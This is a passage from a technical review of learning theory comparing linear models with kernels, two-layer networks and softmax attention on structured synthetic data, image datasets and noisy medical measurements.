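| Signal variance r² | Effective dimension | Quadratic part | Cubic part | Quartic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
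| 8 | 128 | 16,000 | 2 million | 270 million |
| 64 | 16 | 256 | 4,100 | 66,000 |

With 5,120 examples, or n = 5d, the kernel can learn only linear functions when r² is 1 or 8. When r² is 64, it learns polynomials up to degree three, so its error falls below the linear error floor even though its features are fixed before training. The kernel is the same in every row, so this gain over linear regression comes from the data.

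The effective dimension reaches its minimum, d₀, when d₀r² equals d, that is, when the signal directions together carry as much variance as all the others. Beyond that point, the kernel does as well as a kernel given only the signal variables.

### What a trained first layer adds

A trained network can align its weight vectors with the signal directions, however weak these are. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with between d₀^ℓ and d₀^(ℓ+1) hidden units can match the best polynomial of degree ℓ + 1 for any value of r. In their experimental setup, this means between 16 and 256 units for a quadratic function, while random features need about a million when r² is 1. The theorem covers what a network can represent, not whether training finds the right weights.

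In the experiments, the target had quadratic, cubic and quartic parts of equal size and no linear part, so linear regression could do no better than predicting the average. A network with 4,096 ReLU units was compared with kernel regression using the neural tangent kernel. The kernel's error was much larger than the network's and rose quickly as r² fell. It reached the error of the best degree-ℓ polynomial at about n = d_eff^ℓ, as predicted. The network's error also rose as r² fell, though more slowly, and the theory does not explain why.

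On the original images of Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of clothing, Ghorbani and colleagues found that a neural network, several kernel methods and a quadratic model had similar accuracy, and only the linear model was clearly worse. They then added random noise to the fine detail of every training and test image, but left alone the coarse structure, which holds over 95 per cent of the variation between images. The noise spread the variance of the inputs over more directions, raising their effective dimension. Kernel methods and random features lost accuracy quickly, while the network lost much less.

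*When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* reports a similar test on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and cats, with 10,000 training images. The network was more accurate than the kernel by 0.6 percentage points without noise and by 4.5 points when the noise was three times as large as the image. These gaps amount to 12 and 90 of the 2,000 test images, so the first is too small to mean much.

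In a reverse experiment, they replaced the coarse structure with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance, so that only the weaker, finer parts of each image carried information about the label. The kernels again lost accuracy faster than the networks, including a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. These experiments suggest that a kernel can match a network on ordinary images because the images vary most along the directions that matter for the label.

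### A single strong direction in the proportional limit

In *Learning in the Presence of Low-dimensional Structure*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2023) asked how strong the signal must be when n is proportional to d. Their inputs have variance 1 + θ along one direction and 1 along the others, with θ growing like d^β. The target is a degree-p polynomial of the input's projection onto the high-variance direction.

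Kernel regression learns this target if and only if β is at least 1 − 1/p. The effective dimension gives the same condition. Since d_eff is about d/θ, learning a degree-p target takes (d/θ)^p examples, which is at most order d when θ is at least d^(1−1/p). For a cubic target with d = 1,000, θ must be at least about 100.

For a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, β above 1 − 1/k is enough, where k is the information exponent. The target z³ has a linear part, so k is 1 and any positive β is enough. For z³ − 3z, k and p are both 3, and the theorem gives the network no advantage over the kernel. The network's condition is not necessary, since some networks learn z² from isotropic inputs with n proportional to d.

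A strong direction in the inputs can also hinder learning. Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023) show in *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* that the standard simplified training method, which rescales each weight vector to length one after every step, can miss the target's direction when the inputs have such a spike.

The strong direction helps fixed features only if it aligns with the target's direction. Demir and Doğan (2024), in *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition*, let α be the cosine of the angle between the two directions. They prove that random features are still equivalent to a noisy linear model if θα/√(1 + θα²) stays bounded as d grows. A strong direction chosen at random has α of about 1/√d, so the condition holds for every θ their theory covers, up to order √d.

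Simulations with 400 inputs, 500 hidden units and θ = 20 compared the best linear activation function with the best cubic one. Their errors were nearly the same for α up to 0.3, and the cubic one was clearly better above 0.6. With α = 1, the errors separated once θ passed about 11. The proof gives only a sufficient condition for linear behaviour, so it does not determine where nonlinearity starts to help. In the 2023 kernel result, the threshold for a quadratic part is θ of order √d, and √d is 20 here, which is roughly consistent with the simulations.

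Even with strong, well-aligned inputs, a nonlinear model may not outperform a linear one. With a ReLU target, tanh features did no better than the noisy linear model, because tanh has no quadratic part to match the target's. ReLU features do have a quadratic part, but their test error peaked at intermediate sample sizes, making them worse there than the best linear activation.

Demir and Doğan also tested the theory on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and automobiles, replacing some true labels with random ones to weaken the correlation between inputs and labels. As the correlation increased, the gap between random features and the matched linear model widened. They never trained the first layer, so none of this gain came from feature learning.

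*Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (Demir and Doğan, 2025) studies inputs drawn from a mixture of Gaussians with different covariances. After one gradient step, the network performs like a polynomial model whose degree depends on the step size multiplied by the largest variance of the inputs. A step of constant size on widely spread inputs can therefore make a network as nonlinear as a much larger step on nearly isotropic ones.

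### Clusters arranged like an exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues (2021) turned it into a learning problem with four Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. The centres lie in a plane at the corners of a square, each at distance 1 from the origin, and every cloud has standard deviation s in all d directions. Clouds at opposite corners have the same label, +1 for one pair and −1 for the other.

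With the axes along the sides of the square, the label is the sign of the product of the two centre coordinates. Both classes are centred on the origin, so the average of y·x is zero and the label has no linear part. Linear regression can do no better than a constant. (A line that cuts off one corner would classify three of the four clouds correctly, but squared loss does not favour it.)

A classifier that knows the centres assigns each input to the nearest one. It makes a mistake when noise flips the sign of exactly one of the two coordinates, since two flips lead back to the same label. Its error rate is

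½ (1 − erf(1/(2s))²),

which no classifier can beat. The rate is 2.5 per cent at s² = 0.1, 14 per cent at s = 0.5 and 36 per cent at s = 1.

### Why random features fail on close clusters

A random hidden unit with a weight vector w of length one receives w·x. The cloud's centre c contributes w·c, which is only about 1/√d in size, while the noise contributes a term of size about s. To a first approximation, the centre therefore shifts the unit's average output in proportion to w·c. Opposite centres shift it by equal and opposite amounts, so the four clouds still form an exclusive-or in feature space, and a linear fit on those features fails.

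The activation function's curvature adds a shift proportional to (w·c)², which is the same for opposite centres and could separate the classes. But this shift is too weak to use unless N is of order d², as with the quadratic part of a single-index target.

Refinetti and colleagues find that the error depends on s√d/min(n, N)^(1/4), so random features beat guessing only if n and N are both larger than about s⁴d². The squared effective dimension scales the same way. The input variance is s² + 1/2 in the plane of the centres and s² in the other directions. When s is small, the first is larger by a factor of about 1/(2s²), so the squared effective dimension is about 4s⁴d².

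With n proportional to d and s fixed, random features and kernels therefore do no better than guessing as d grows. They can improve on this only if the distance between the clouds grows at least as fast as d^(1/4). At that rate, the variance along the centres' plane is of order √d, the same threshold as for a quadratic target with one strong direction. If the distance grows like √d, w·c is no longer small, so the activation function transforms the arrangement of the clouds nonlinearly and the error of random features goes to zero.

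Refinetti and colleagues also consider clouds that are far apart in one direction, at distances of order √d, and close together in a second. Random features then do better than guessing, but their error stops improving as d grows, and a trained network reaches a lower error. The features are nonlinear along the first direction. Along the second they can fit only linear functions, but the slopes can depend on the position along the first, as in conditional Gaussian equivalence.

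### Four trained units

A trained network with only four ReLU units nearly reaches the best possible error, whether the clusters are close together or far apart. Refinetti and colleagues train both layers by stochastic gradient descent on the squared loss, with one new example per step. They describe training with a small set of equations whose predictions agree with simulations at d = 1,000. The four weight vectors turn towards the four centres, so that each unit has its largest output on one cluster, and its second-layer weight gives that cluster's label. Training then moves the weights slightly away from the centres because this lowers the squared error.

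Adding hidden units makes training more reliable but does not lower the final error, which comes from the overlap between the clouds. In 20 runs for each width, with 800 inputs and s² = 0.1, the share of networks that reached the good solution rose with the number of hidden units. A penalty on the weights only increased the test error.

When the clusters are close together, random features perform no better than chance, while a network with four trained units is nearly optimal on the same data. The network does better because its units can change direction in response to the labels.

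The number of examples the network needs grows in proportion to d, but the constant can be large. In a run with eight units, 1,000 input variables and s = 0.05, the weights were best aligned with the centres after about 300 examples per input variable, or 300,000 in total, which is about a third of d². The equations also start from weights that are already partly aligned with the centres. Starting from random weights probably multiplies the number of examples needed by a factor of log d, as for z².

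The 2025 paper *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* studies the same problem through the Hessian of the first layer. It predicts the bulk and the outliers of the Hessian's eigenvalues at the start of training and after one third and two thirds of the steps. These predictions can be compared directly with the measured spectrum.

### Distant clusters and redundant inputs

Learning takes far fewer examples when the clusters are widely separated. Cornacchia and Massoulié divide the d inputs into a fixed number of groups. Each group has a hidden variable, equal to +1 or −1, and every input in the group is a noisy copy of it. The label can be any function of the hidden variables. With two groups and Gaussian noise, using the product of the two variables as the label gives an exclusive-or mixture whose centres are about √d apart. Genes that share a regulator are a natural example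 of such redundant measurements.

A two-layer network can provably learn the label from a number of examples that grows like a power of log d, far fewer than the d examples that linear regression needs even for a linear target. Training takes one gradient step on the first layer and then fits the second layer, using fresh examples for each step. The theorem assumes that every group carries a fixed share of the signal and that the activation function is a polynomial whose degree is at least 2 to the power of the number of groups.

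Most of this gain probably comes from the data. At distances of order √d, the effective dimension no longer grows with d, so a kernel should also need only a fixed number of examples. The theorem shows that gradient descent can use this redundancy, but it does not compare the network with a method that uses fixed features.

Results about trained networks are harder to prove when the clusters are closer together. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) notes that an earlier analysis of the XOR mixture required the separation between clusters to grow with the dimension. The 2026 paper analyses training both layers at the same time on unbounded Gaussian inputs.

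### Structure that the covariance does not show

In the examples so far, the inputs vary more in the directions that matter, which lowers the effective dimension. A direction can also be hidden in the shape of the input distribution. *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* (Székely and Bardone, 2023) studies inputs with one special direction that appears only in correlations among four or more variables. The student must distinguish these inputs from isotropic Gaussian ones. In the paper's experiments, neural networks learned to do this with on the order of d² examples, while random features did no better than guessing at that sample size.

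Gaussian equivalence relies on the central limit theorem, which makes a projection of the input look Gaussian when it combines many independent parts. This can fail along the directions that separate the classes. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) studies this failure for inputs that are linear combinations of random factors. A linear benchmark computed from only the mean and covariance can therefore be wrong for data with non-Gaussian structure, even when n is only proportional to d. By contrast, the failure that Wen and colleagues found with isotropic Gaussian inputs appears only when n is of order d².

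## Attention layers against linear models

The networks in the previous sections take a single vector of input variables. An attention layer takes a sequence of vectors and outputs weighted averages of them, using weights computed from the vectors themselves. Attention layers are the main component of transformers, the networks behind large language models, where each vector, or token, represents a word or part of a word. A linear function can also average tokens, but it uses the same weights for every input. Comparing attention with a linear model therefore tests whether the layer has learned to set its weights based on the tokens' content.

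### How the layer computes its weights

The input is a sequence of L tokens x₁, …, x_L, each a vector of d numbers. To produce the output at position i, the layer first gives every token j a score,

sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ),

where Q and K are trainable matrices. It then turns the scores into weights and takes the average:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ), outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ,

where V is a third trainable matrix. The function that turns scores into weights is the softmax. Its weights are positive and add up to one. Two tokens with scores 0 and 2 get weights 0.12 and 0.88. If a third token with score 2 joins them, the weights become 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47, so each weight depends on all the tokens.

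Attention scores depend only on the tokens' contents, so they carry no information about token order. Practitioners add a different vector to the token at each position so that the scores also depend on position.

The theory usually keeps the sequence length L fixed while the token dimension d and the number of example sequences n grow in proportion. If the query and key matrices Q and K have only a few rows, the attention weights depend on the input through a few projections. This is similar to targets that depend on a few directions, and similar methods apply.

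### A teacher that mixes position and content

In a 2024 paper, Cui and colleagues studied a teacher that uses both the position and the content of tokens. In their main example, a sequence has two tokens, x₁ and x₂, whose coordinates are independent Gaussian variables with variance 0.25. The teacher's first output is w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂, where w = 0.3 · 0.6 + 0.7 · s. The 0.6 is a fixed weight based on position, and s is a weight based on content. To compute s, the teacher projects both tokens onto a hidden direction, which gives two numbers h₁ and h₂, and applies the softmax to the scores h₁² and h₁h₂. The softmax weight on the first token is s. The second output has the same form as the first.

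The student is a single attention layer. One trainable vector serves as both Q and K, and V is the identity. Before computing the scores, the student adds 1 to every coordinate of the first token and subtracts 1 from every coordinate of the second.

The linear baseline multiplies the sequence by a trainable 2 × 2 matrix W, or L × L in general. The entries of W are the weights for mixing the tokens. They cannot depend on content, so the baseline can only use position. It needs very little data because it has only four weights, and with d = 1,000, a single example supplies 2,000 output numbers to fit them. Cui and colleagues show that for any fixed ratio of n to d, the trained matrix equals the one that unlimited data would give, which is the teacher's mixing matrix averaged over inputs. In the example above, this average gives each token a weight of about 0.57 on itself and 0.43 on the other.

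The same formula gives the baseline an error of about 0.002 per output number, against a variance of about 0.13. A general linear map from 2,000 inputs to 2,000 outputs has four million weights, but even with unlimited data it could improve on W only along the hidden direction, one of 1,000. The baseline's error is therefore the lowest a linear map can reach in the limit. The content rule changes w by only about 0.06 in a typical sequence, which leaves little to gain.

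### Two thresholds for attention

Cui and colleagues found two solutions, either of which can have the lowest training loss. In the positional solution, the student's vector aligns with the position vectors and is uncorrelated with the teacher's hidden direction. In the semantic solution, the reverse is true.

Below a first threshold in n/d, the positional solution has the lower training loss, and attention does worse than the linear layer. The student needs a nonzero vector to make its scores depend on position, but that vector also makes them depend on the tokens' contents. Because the vector is unrelated to the hidden direction, this dependence only adds noise to the attention weights, and the linear layer's 2 × 2 matrix has no such noise.

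Above the first threshold, the semantic solution has the lower training loss, and the test error drops noticeably. Attention outperforms the linear layer only above a second threshold, which was at least as high as the first in every setting that Cui and colleagues tried. The first threshold rises as the teacher relies more on position, because the content rule is then harder to detect.

The theory assumes that a message-passing algorithm converges. Cui and colleagues did not prove this, but the theory agreed well with simulations at d = 1,000, averaged over 24 runs per point. The simulations started gradient descent close to the solutions, using the position vector below the first threshold and the teacher's own direction above it, which a student that has to find that direction would not know.

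Training from random starts was much less reliable. At n = 2d and d = 100, Adam sometimes reached the positional solution and sometimes the semantic one. In larger dimensions, it reached the semantic solution less often than the positional one, and many runs reached neither. The thresholds therefore describe which solution fits the training data best, as the specialisation thresholds of two-layer networks do, and give little information about what training reaches.

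Cui and colleagues also varied the architecture in simulations. The switch from position to content still occurred, but it needed more data when the student had separate Q and K vectors or when the two tokens were correlated. Adding a trainable V changed little.

### Finding the one relevant token

Language models often have to retrieve one fact from a long text. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which models with softmax attention were consistently better at this than models with alternatives that need less computation, though the two performed similarly on general language tasks. To explain the difference, the paper analyses a task where the label depends on a single token.

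Each sequence has one relevant token, whose position changes from one sequence to the next. The label is the projection of that token onto a hidden direction v*. A second hidden direction k* marks the relevant token. In one version of the task, the relevant token is the one with the largest projection onto k*. In another, its projection onto k* is larger on average than those of the other tokens.

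The student computes scores χⱼ = xⱼ·k and values zⱼ = xⱼ·v with two trainable vectors k and v (up to a scaling factor). It predicts the weighted sum of the values, with softmax weights or with one of several alternatives. Linear attention uses 1 + χⱼ as the weight, so its prediction is

Σⱼ xⱼ·v + Σⱼ (xⱼ·k)(xⱼ·v).

Linear attention is a quadratic function of the input. Its name refers to the linear step from scores to weights. The constant 1 supplies the function's linear part, and without it the gradient at random initialization vanishes in the limit, as it does for other targets without a linear part.

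Softmax attention can reach the lowest error possible with unlimited data. The best prediction averages the values, weighting each token by the probability that it is the relevant one. In both versions of the task, this probability is proportional to exp(c·xⱼ·k*) for some constant c, by Bayes' rule. Softmax attention computes exactly this average when k = ck* and v = v*.

Linear attention cannot reach this error. When the relevant token is the one with the largest projection, Duranthon and colleagues find that the lowest error of linear attention is 1 − (1 + m²)/L, where m is the average of the largest of L standard Gaussian variables. This result assumes that k and v do not mix the two hidden directions. The best truly linear function gives every token the weight 1/L, because the relevant token is equally likely to be at any position. Its error is 1 − 1/L, compared with a label variance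 of 1.

| Tokens L | Best linear function | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0 |

The quadratic term helps most in short sequences. In long ones, the weights 1 + χⱼ are spread over too many irrelevant tokens, and linear attention does little better than predicting zero.

In the second version of the task, the relevant token's average projection shifts by √ν. Linear attention has error L(L − 1)/(L² + ν(L − 1)), which falls roughly as L/ν when the signal is strong. The error of softmax attention falls exponentially in ν.

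Softmax attention also handles sequences of different lengths better than linear attention. Suppose nothing marks the relevant token and the length is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Softmax attention can then give every token a weight of 1/length, for an error of 0.39. Linear attention has to use the same weight at every length, for an error of 0.50. Two other functions, an S-shaped curve applied to each score separately and a normalised function that grows more slowly than the exponential, had errors between those of linear and softmax attention.

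### The gap with limited data

These errors are for unlimited data. Duranthon and colleagues used the replica method to calculate the test error when the number of examples is proportional to d and training includes a penalty on k and v. They tuned the penalties separately for each case to minimize this error. With sequences of three tokens, softmax attention had a lower error than linear attention in every setting they tested.

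They also trained students from random starting weights with a quasi-Newton method, which estimates the curvature of the loss to choose its steps. With the square root of n times d equal to 10,000, the errors closely matched the theory. Training therefore found the predicted solution without a hint, unlike in the experiments of Cui and colleagues.

Softmax attention is no longer Bayes-optimal when the ratio of n to d is fixed. It still has the right form, but training picks one k and one v instead of averaging over the plausible ones. The gap to the Bayes-optimal error closes as n/d grows. The Bayes-optimal error also drops suddenly, and for a range of sample sizes near the drop, the best known efficient algorithm fails to reach it, as in the committee machine.

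### Weak signals in long sequences

A related classification task allows a comparison with ordinary linear classifiers. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025) use sequences of pure Gaussian noise for the negative class. In the positive class, a few tokens at random positions also contain a fixed unit vector ξ scaled by a signal strength θ. Their motivating example is a medical scan in which a lesion may appear anywhere.

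One linear classifier flattens the sequence into a single vector and has a weight for each of its Ld entries. Another averages the tokens first and has d weights. Averaging makes the unknown position of the signal irrelevant but weakens the signal. With R signal tokens, the signal in the average is θR/L and the noise along ξ has standard deviation 1/√L, so the signal-to-noise ratio is θR/√L. With equal class sizes, the best averaging classifier has an error rate of Φ(−θR/(2√L)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian variable.

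This error rate is 47 per cent for a sequence of 1,000 tokens with one signal token of strength 4. When R is fixed, either linear classifier becomes accurate on long sequences only if θ grows faster than √L.

An attention classifier with a trainable query vector q gives each token a score proportional to q·xⱼ, averages the tokens with softmax weights and applies a linear classifier to the result. Barnfield and colleagues prove that its lowest possible error goes to zero if θ stays above √(2 log L) by a constant factor. This threshold is about the size of the largest of L standard Gaussian variables, so the signal token stands out from the noise tokens when θ is above it. For L = 1,000, the threshold is about 3.7, whereas √L is about 32.

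The normalisation in the softmax is essential. Replacing the softmax with an S-shaped function of each score makes the required signal strength grow like √L again. Even if every noise token gets a small weight, their total contribution grows with the length of the sequence, and the weight of a signal token cannot grow to compensate.

Barnfield and colleagues then fix L and let n grow in proportion to d. They start from zero weights, take two gradient steps, and fit the final linear classifier on fresh examples. After one step, q is still zero, so the layer averages all tokens equally, but the classifier's weights already point partly towards ξ. With 10 tokens, 3 of them carrying a signal of strength 6, 20 per cent positive examples and n = d, the cosine between these weights and ξ is 0.75. The second step uses the weights to point q towards ξ, and the cosine between q and ξ approaches 1 at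 a rate of d/n.

The second step can also turn q the wrong way, so that attention favours the noise tokens. This depends on the class sizes, the signal strength and the learning rates. When n/d is large, the loss is logistic and positive examples are in the minority, a large enough learning rate for the classifier's constant term prevents it.

The proof gives the exact test error after this procedure, and the attention classifier outperforms both linear classifiers at finite L. Two steps are enough because the label has a linear part, which the first step finds, as in the two-layer networks trained for one step.

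### Regression posed inside a prompt

Softmax attention loses its advantage when the best method is itself linear. In in-context learning, a model receives a prompt with several solved examples and a new question, and must answer without changing its weights. If the prompt poses a regression problem, it lists L pairs (xₖ, yₖ), with yₖ = w·xₖ plus noise, followed by a new input x_q, and the model must predict w·x_q. Each prompt has its own w, so only the examples in the prompt can be used to estimate it, and L plays the role of n.

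If w has independent Gaussian entries of equal variance, tuned ridge regression on the prompt's examples is again optimal. In *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, Boursier and Boyer (2026) compared ridge regression with trained single-layer attention models, using 5 input variables and label noise of variance 0.1. Linear attention consistently outperformed softmax attention. The gap narrowed as the prompt grew longer, and the errors of both appeared to approach the noise variance, the lowest possible error.

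Linear attention does well here because its weighted sum contains the products it needs. With the scores as weights and the labels as values, it predicts

(1/L) Σₖ yₖ (xₖ·Mx_q)

for some matrix M. If M is a multiple of the identity, this is the prediction from XᵀY/L, the same crude regression estimate that the first gradient step gives a two-layer network. It is linear in the labels and in the new input, as ridge regression is, but the attention layer cannot invert the prompt's own covariance matrix.

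On Boursier and Boyer's data, the best choice of M gives an error of 6.5/(L + 6.5) above the noise, where L is the number of examples. With 20 examples, this error is 0.25, compared with about 0.03 for ridge regression. With 100 examples, the errors are 0.06 and 0.005. Linear attention beats softmax on this task but uses the examples much less efficiently than ridge regression.

Softmax catches up on long prompts because of a property of Gaussian variables. Given a new input z, a softmax layer multiplies the density of the tokens by exp(u·x), where u is a linear function of z, and averages the tokens under the new density. For a Gaussian with mean m and covariance Γ, this multiplication shifts the mean to m + Γu and changes nothing else. The output is therefore linear in z when the prompt is infinitely long. The layer can still adapt to each prompt because Γ contains the covariances between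 inputs and labels, which determine w. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) proves a similar equivalence for layers with several softmax heads (attention units that work in parallel).

Boursier and Boyer bound how much a softmax attention layer's output and gradients differ between a finite and an infinite prompt. They use these bounds to prove that, from suitable starting weights, gradient descent with very small steps brings the layer's error as close as desired to the optimum if the prompt is long enough. The theorem does not give the required length.

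The comparison is less clear for in-context classification. *In-context classification* (2026) compares trained softmax layers with theoretical predictions for linear attention. Softmax had lower loss in one setting and higher loss in another.

### Gaussian mixtures

When the tokens are Gaussian and the prompt is very long, softmax attention has nothing to select, because all the tokens come from the same Gaussian. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (Gabet, Boursier and Boyer, October 2026) studies what changes when they come from several Gaussians. Earlier work on mixtures had already shown a performance gap between feed-forward networks and models with fixed features.

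Suppose there are two clusters with means m₁ and m₂, shares π₁ and π₂ and the same covariance S. Multiplying the density by exp(u·x) again shifts the mean of each cluster by Su, but it also changes the relative sizes of the clusters. For an infinite prompt, the output of a softmax layer is

V·S·Uz + V(α₁(z)m₁ + α₂(z)m₂),

where U combines the query and key matrices and αₖ(z) is proportional to πₖ exp(mₖ·Uz). The first term is linear in the new input z. In the second, z determines how much weight each cluster receives. Linear attention gives V(S + π₁m₁m₁ᵀ + π₂m₂m₂ᵀ)Uz, a fixed matrix multiplied by z. In this setting linear attention really is a linear function of the new input, however many layers and heads it has, so no amount of training can take it below the linear error floor.

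Gabet and colleagues apply this to denoising. A clean point X comes from one of the two clusters. The model receives X plus Gaussian noise and has to reconstruct X. Each cluster has variance γ² in every direction, and the noise has variance ξ². The best reconstruction multiplies the observation by γ²/(γ² + ξ²) and adds ξ²/(γ² + ξ²) times an average of the cluster means, weighted by how likely each cluster is to have produced the observation.

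This has the same form as softmax attention. If m₁ and m₂ have the same length, two softmax heads reproduce it exactly. A single head can do so only if γ² = ξ², because the same matrix V multiplies both terms, so their factors must be equal.

The best linear function can have a substantially larger error than the best reconstruction. Suppose the two means are at opposite points, each at distance 3 from the origin, with equal shares, γ² = 1 and ξ² = 4. Along the line through the means, the best linear function has a squared error of 2.86, while the best reconstruction, and therefore a two-head softmax layer, has an error of 2.31. Perpendicular to this line, both have an error of 0.8 per direction, because the two clusters form a single Gaussian in those directions.

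The theorem shows only that the right weights exist. The evidence on whether training finds them comes from a two-dimensional experiment, in which stochastic gradient descent brought the error of a two-head layer close to the optimum.

These weights also depend on the cluster means, so the layer would need new weights for each mixture. Gabet and colleagues avoid this by adding the input z to each head's output, as transformers usually do, and combining the two results linearly. One set of weights is then optimal for every pair of distinct means of equal length and any cluster shares, as long as γ² and ξ² stay the same. The layer gets the means and shares from the prompt.

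The optimal rule for telling the two clusters apart is linear when they have the same covariance. A single softmax head can represent that rule, and if the means are not exactly opposite, every local minimum of the logistic loss is also a global one. Training may still fail to converge, because the loss can approach its minimum while the weights grow without limit. In experiments with 20 input variables and opposite means, training quickly came close to the optimal error.

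## Linear and flexible models on measured data

Most of the comparisons so far used synthetic data with a known target. Researchers can still fit a linear model and a flexible one, such as a neural network, a kernel method or an ensemble of decision trees, to the same medical records or photographs. On medical data, the two often perform about equally well. What this means depends on how well the linear theory describes real data and on how people measured and prepared the inputs.

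### Predicting the error of a linear fit

Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, proved a formula for the test error of ridge regression on Gaussian features and applied it to real images. The formula depends on the covariance matrix of the features, the average product of each feature and the label, and the average squared label. A large dataset gives good estimates of all three.

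The first experiments used ridge regression to tell odd from even handwritten digits in MNIST. The regression used the raw pixels, random erf features, the output of a fixed image transform, or the kernel that the random features approach at infinite width. The measured errors followed the predicted curves, including the peak where the number of examples reaches the number of features.

The formula also worked on features from a trained network. Loureiro and colleagues trained a network on Fashion-MNIST to separate clothes worn above the waist from clothes worn below it, removed its last layer, and fitted ridge regression to the remaining 2,352 features. They had trained the network on the full dataset, so the experiment tests the formula, not how well the network generalises.

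Images are far from Gaussian, but the squared error of ridge regression depends on large covariance matrices, which behave alike for a broad class of distributions. As in the experiments of Wen and colleagues, the Gaussian theory held for squared error but not for classification. The formula failed to predict the share of wrong classifications on the Fashion-MNIST features or to work for logistic regression on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. It also became less accurate as n approached the size of the dataset. The formula assumes that a student with enough examples can recover the labelling rule exactly, so its predicted error goes to zero while the real error does not.

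Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested a formula that needs only the training data. Generalised cross-validation, a method from 1978, estimates the test error of ridge regression as

training error / (average of λ/(λ + xᵢ))²,

where the xᵢ are the n eigenvalues of XXᵀ/n. The erf target makes a quick check. At n = 5d, least squares has a training error of 0.032. As λ goes to zero, the average approaches the share of eigenvalues equal to zero, which is 0.8. The estimate is 0.032/0.64 = 0.050, the same test error that the exact formula gives.

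Wei and colleagues applied the estimate to kernel regression with the tangent kernels of ResNets, image-recognition networks with 18 to 101 layers, on five image datasets. More than 90 per cent of the estimates were within 0.09 of the measured error. They also tried a formula that assumes the true weights have no preferred direction, with its signal and noise levels fitted to the measured errors. For an untrained network on Fashion-MNIST, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.08 with the measured error, compared with 0.996 for cross-validation. On image data, the way a target lines up with the strong directions of the features evidently has a large effect on the error.

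*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) treats the images as if they were Gaussian and needs only the covariance matrix of the pixels and the polynomial parts of the target. Each product of input directions becomes a feature whose strength is the product of the variances along those directions, times a constant that depends on the kernel and the degree.

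Suppose the kernel is a wide Gaussian and the two strongest directions each have variance 0.1, in units of the squared kernel width. Their product has strength 0.01, the same as a linear function of a direction with variance 0.01. The kernel will therefore learn the product before it learns linear functions of directions with variance below 0.01. With isotropic inputs, it learns every linear function before any product.

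The predicted errors matched measured ones on ImageNet and two other image collections. The underlying approximation got worse as the data became simpler, from natural photographs to house numbers to handwritten digits to tables of measurements, because simpler data look less Gaussian. The theory is therefore weakest for medical data, which usually come as tables. Karkada and colleagues also trained networks whose features could change, and these learned the polynomials in the order predicted for the kernel.

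### Raw inputs and learned features

These formulas apply to any fixed features, and a model that is linear in its features need not be linear in the raw inputs. The target x₁x₂ has no linear part, so a linear model on x₁ and x₂ predicts it no better than a constant does. Adding the product as a third input makes the linear model exact. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) therefore define "linear" relative to a fixed set of input features in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*.

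A pretrained network supplies thousands of such features. Wei and colleagues took ResNets pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs and compared three ways of reusing them on a new dataset: fine-tuning the whole network, running kernel regression with its tangent kernel, and fitting a linear model to its last-layer activations. The table gives the share of test images each method misclassified.

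| Dataset | Fine-tuning | Tangent kernel | Linear model on last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 6.7% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.9% | 19.0% | 33.9% |
| Flowers-102 | 5.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Food-101 | 15.3% | 21.3% | 33.7% |

The methods in the last two columns are both linear regressions on features that many nonlinear layers produced, so the 14 per cent error on CIFAR-10 does not mean that a linear function of the pixels could do as well. If fine-tuning had only matched the last-layer fit, that would not have been evidence against nonlinear learning, because the network had already done that learning on ImageNet.

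Pretraining improves the features by lining them up with the target. Wei and colleagues found that it also spread the images over more dimensions. The eigenvalues of pretrained features decayed more slowly than those of random ones, which by itself would raise the error. On CIFAR-10, the squared error of the best ridge fit fell as n^(−0.059) with the tangent features of a random ResNet and as n^(−0.162) with those of a pretrained one. At these rates, halving the error takes about 70 times as many examples with the pretrained features and more than 100,000 times as many with the random ones.

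Untrained features can also help if they suit the problem. *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2025) analyses recurrent networks with fixed weights, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. Ridge regression on their outputs can beat ordinary ridge regression when data are scarce and the task needs only a short memory. With more data, ordinary ridge regression does better.

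### How noise in the inputs hides nonlinearity

The inputs in medical data contain errors. Schulz and Ritter (2026) note in *Measurement noise limits the advantage of nonlinear models over linear models* that for two decades linear and logistic regression have matched or beaten deep networks, boosted trees and kernel methods on tabular medical data. They argue that this measurement noise is often the reason.

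Suppose the outcome depends on a true value u with mean zero and variance one, but the data contain only a noisy measurement of it. The reliability ρ is the share of the measurement's variance that comes from u. If everything is Gaussian and v is the measurement rescaled to variance one, then u equals √ρ·v plus independent noise of variance 1 − ρ. Averaging over that noise gives

average of u, given v = √ρ·v,

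average of u² − 1, given v = ρ(v² − 1).

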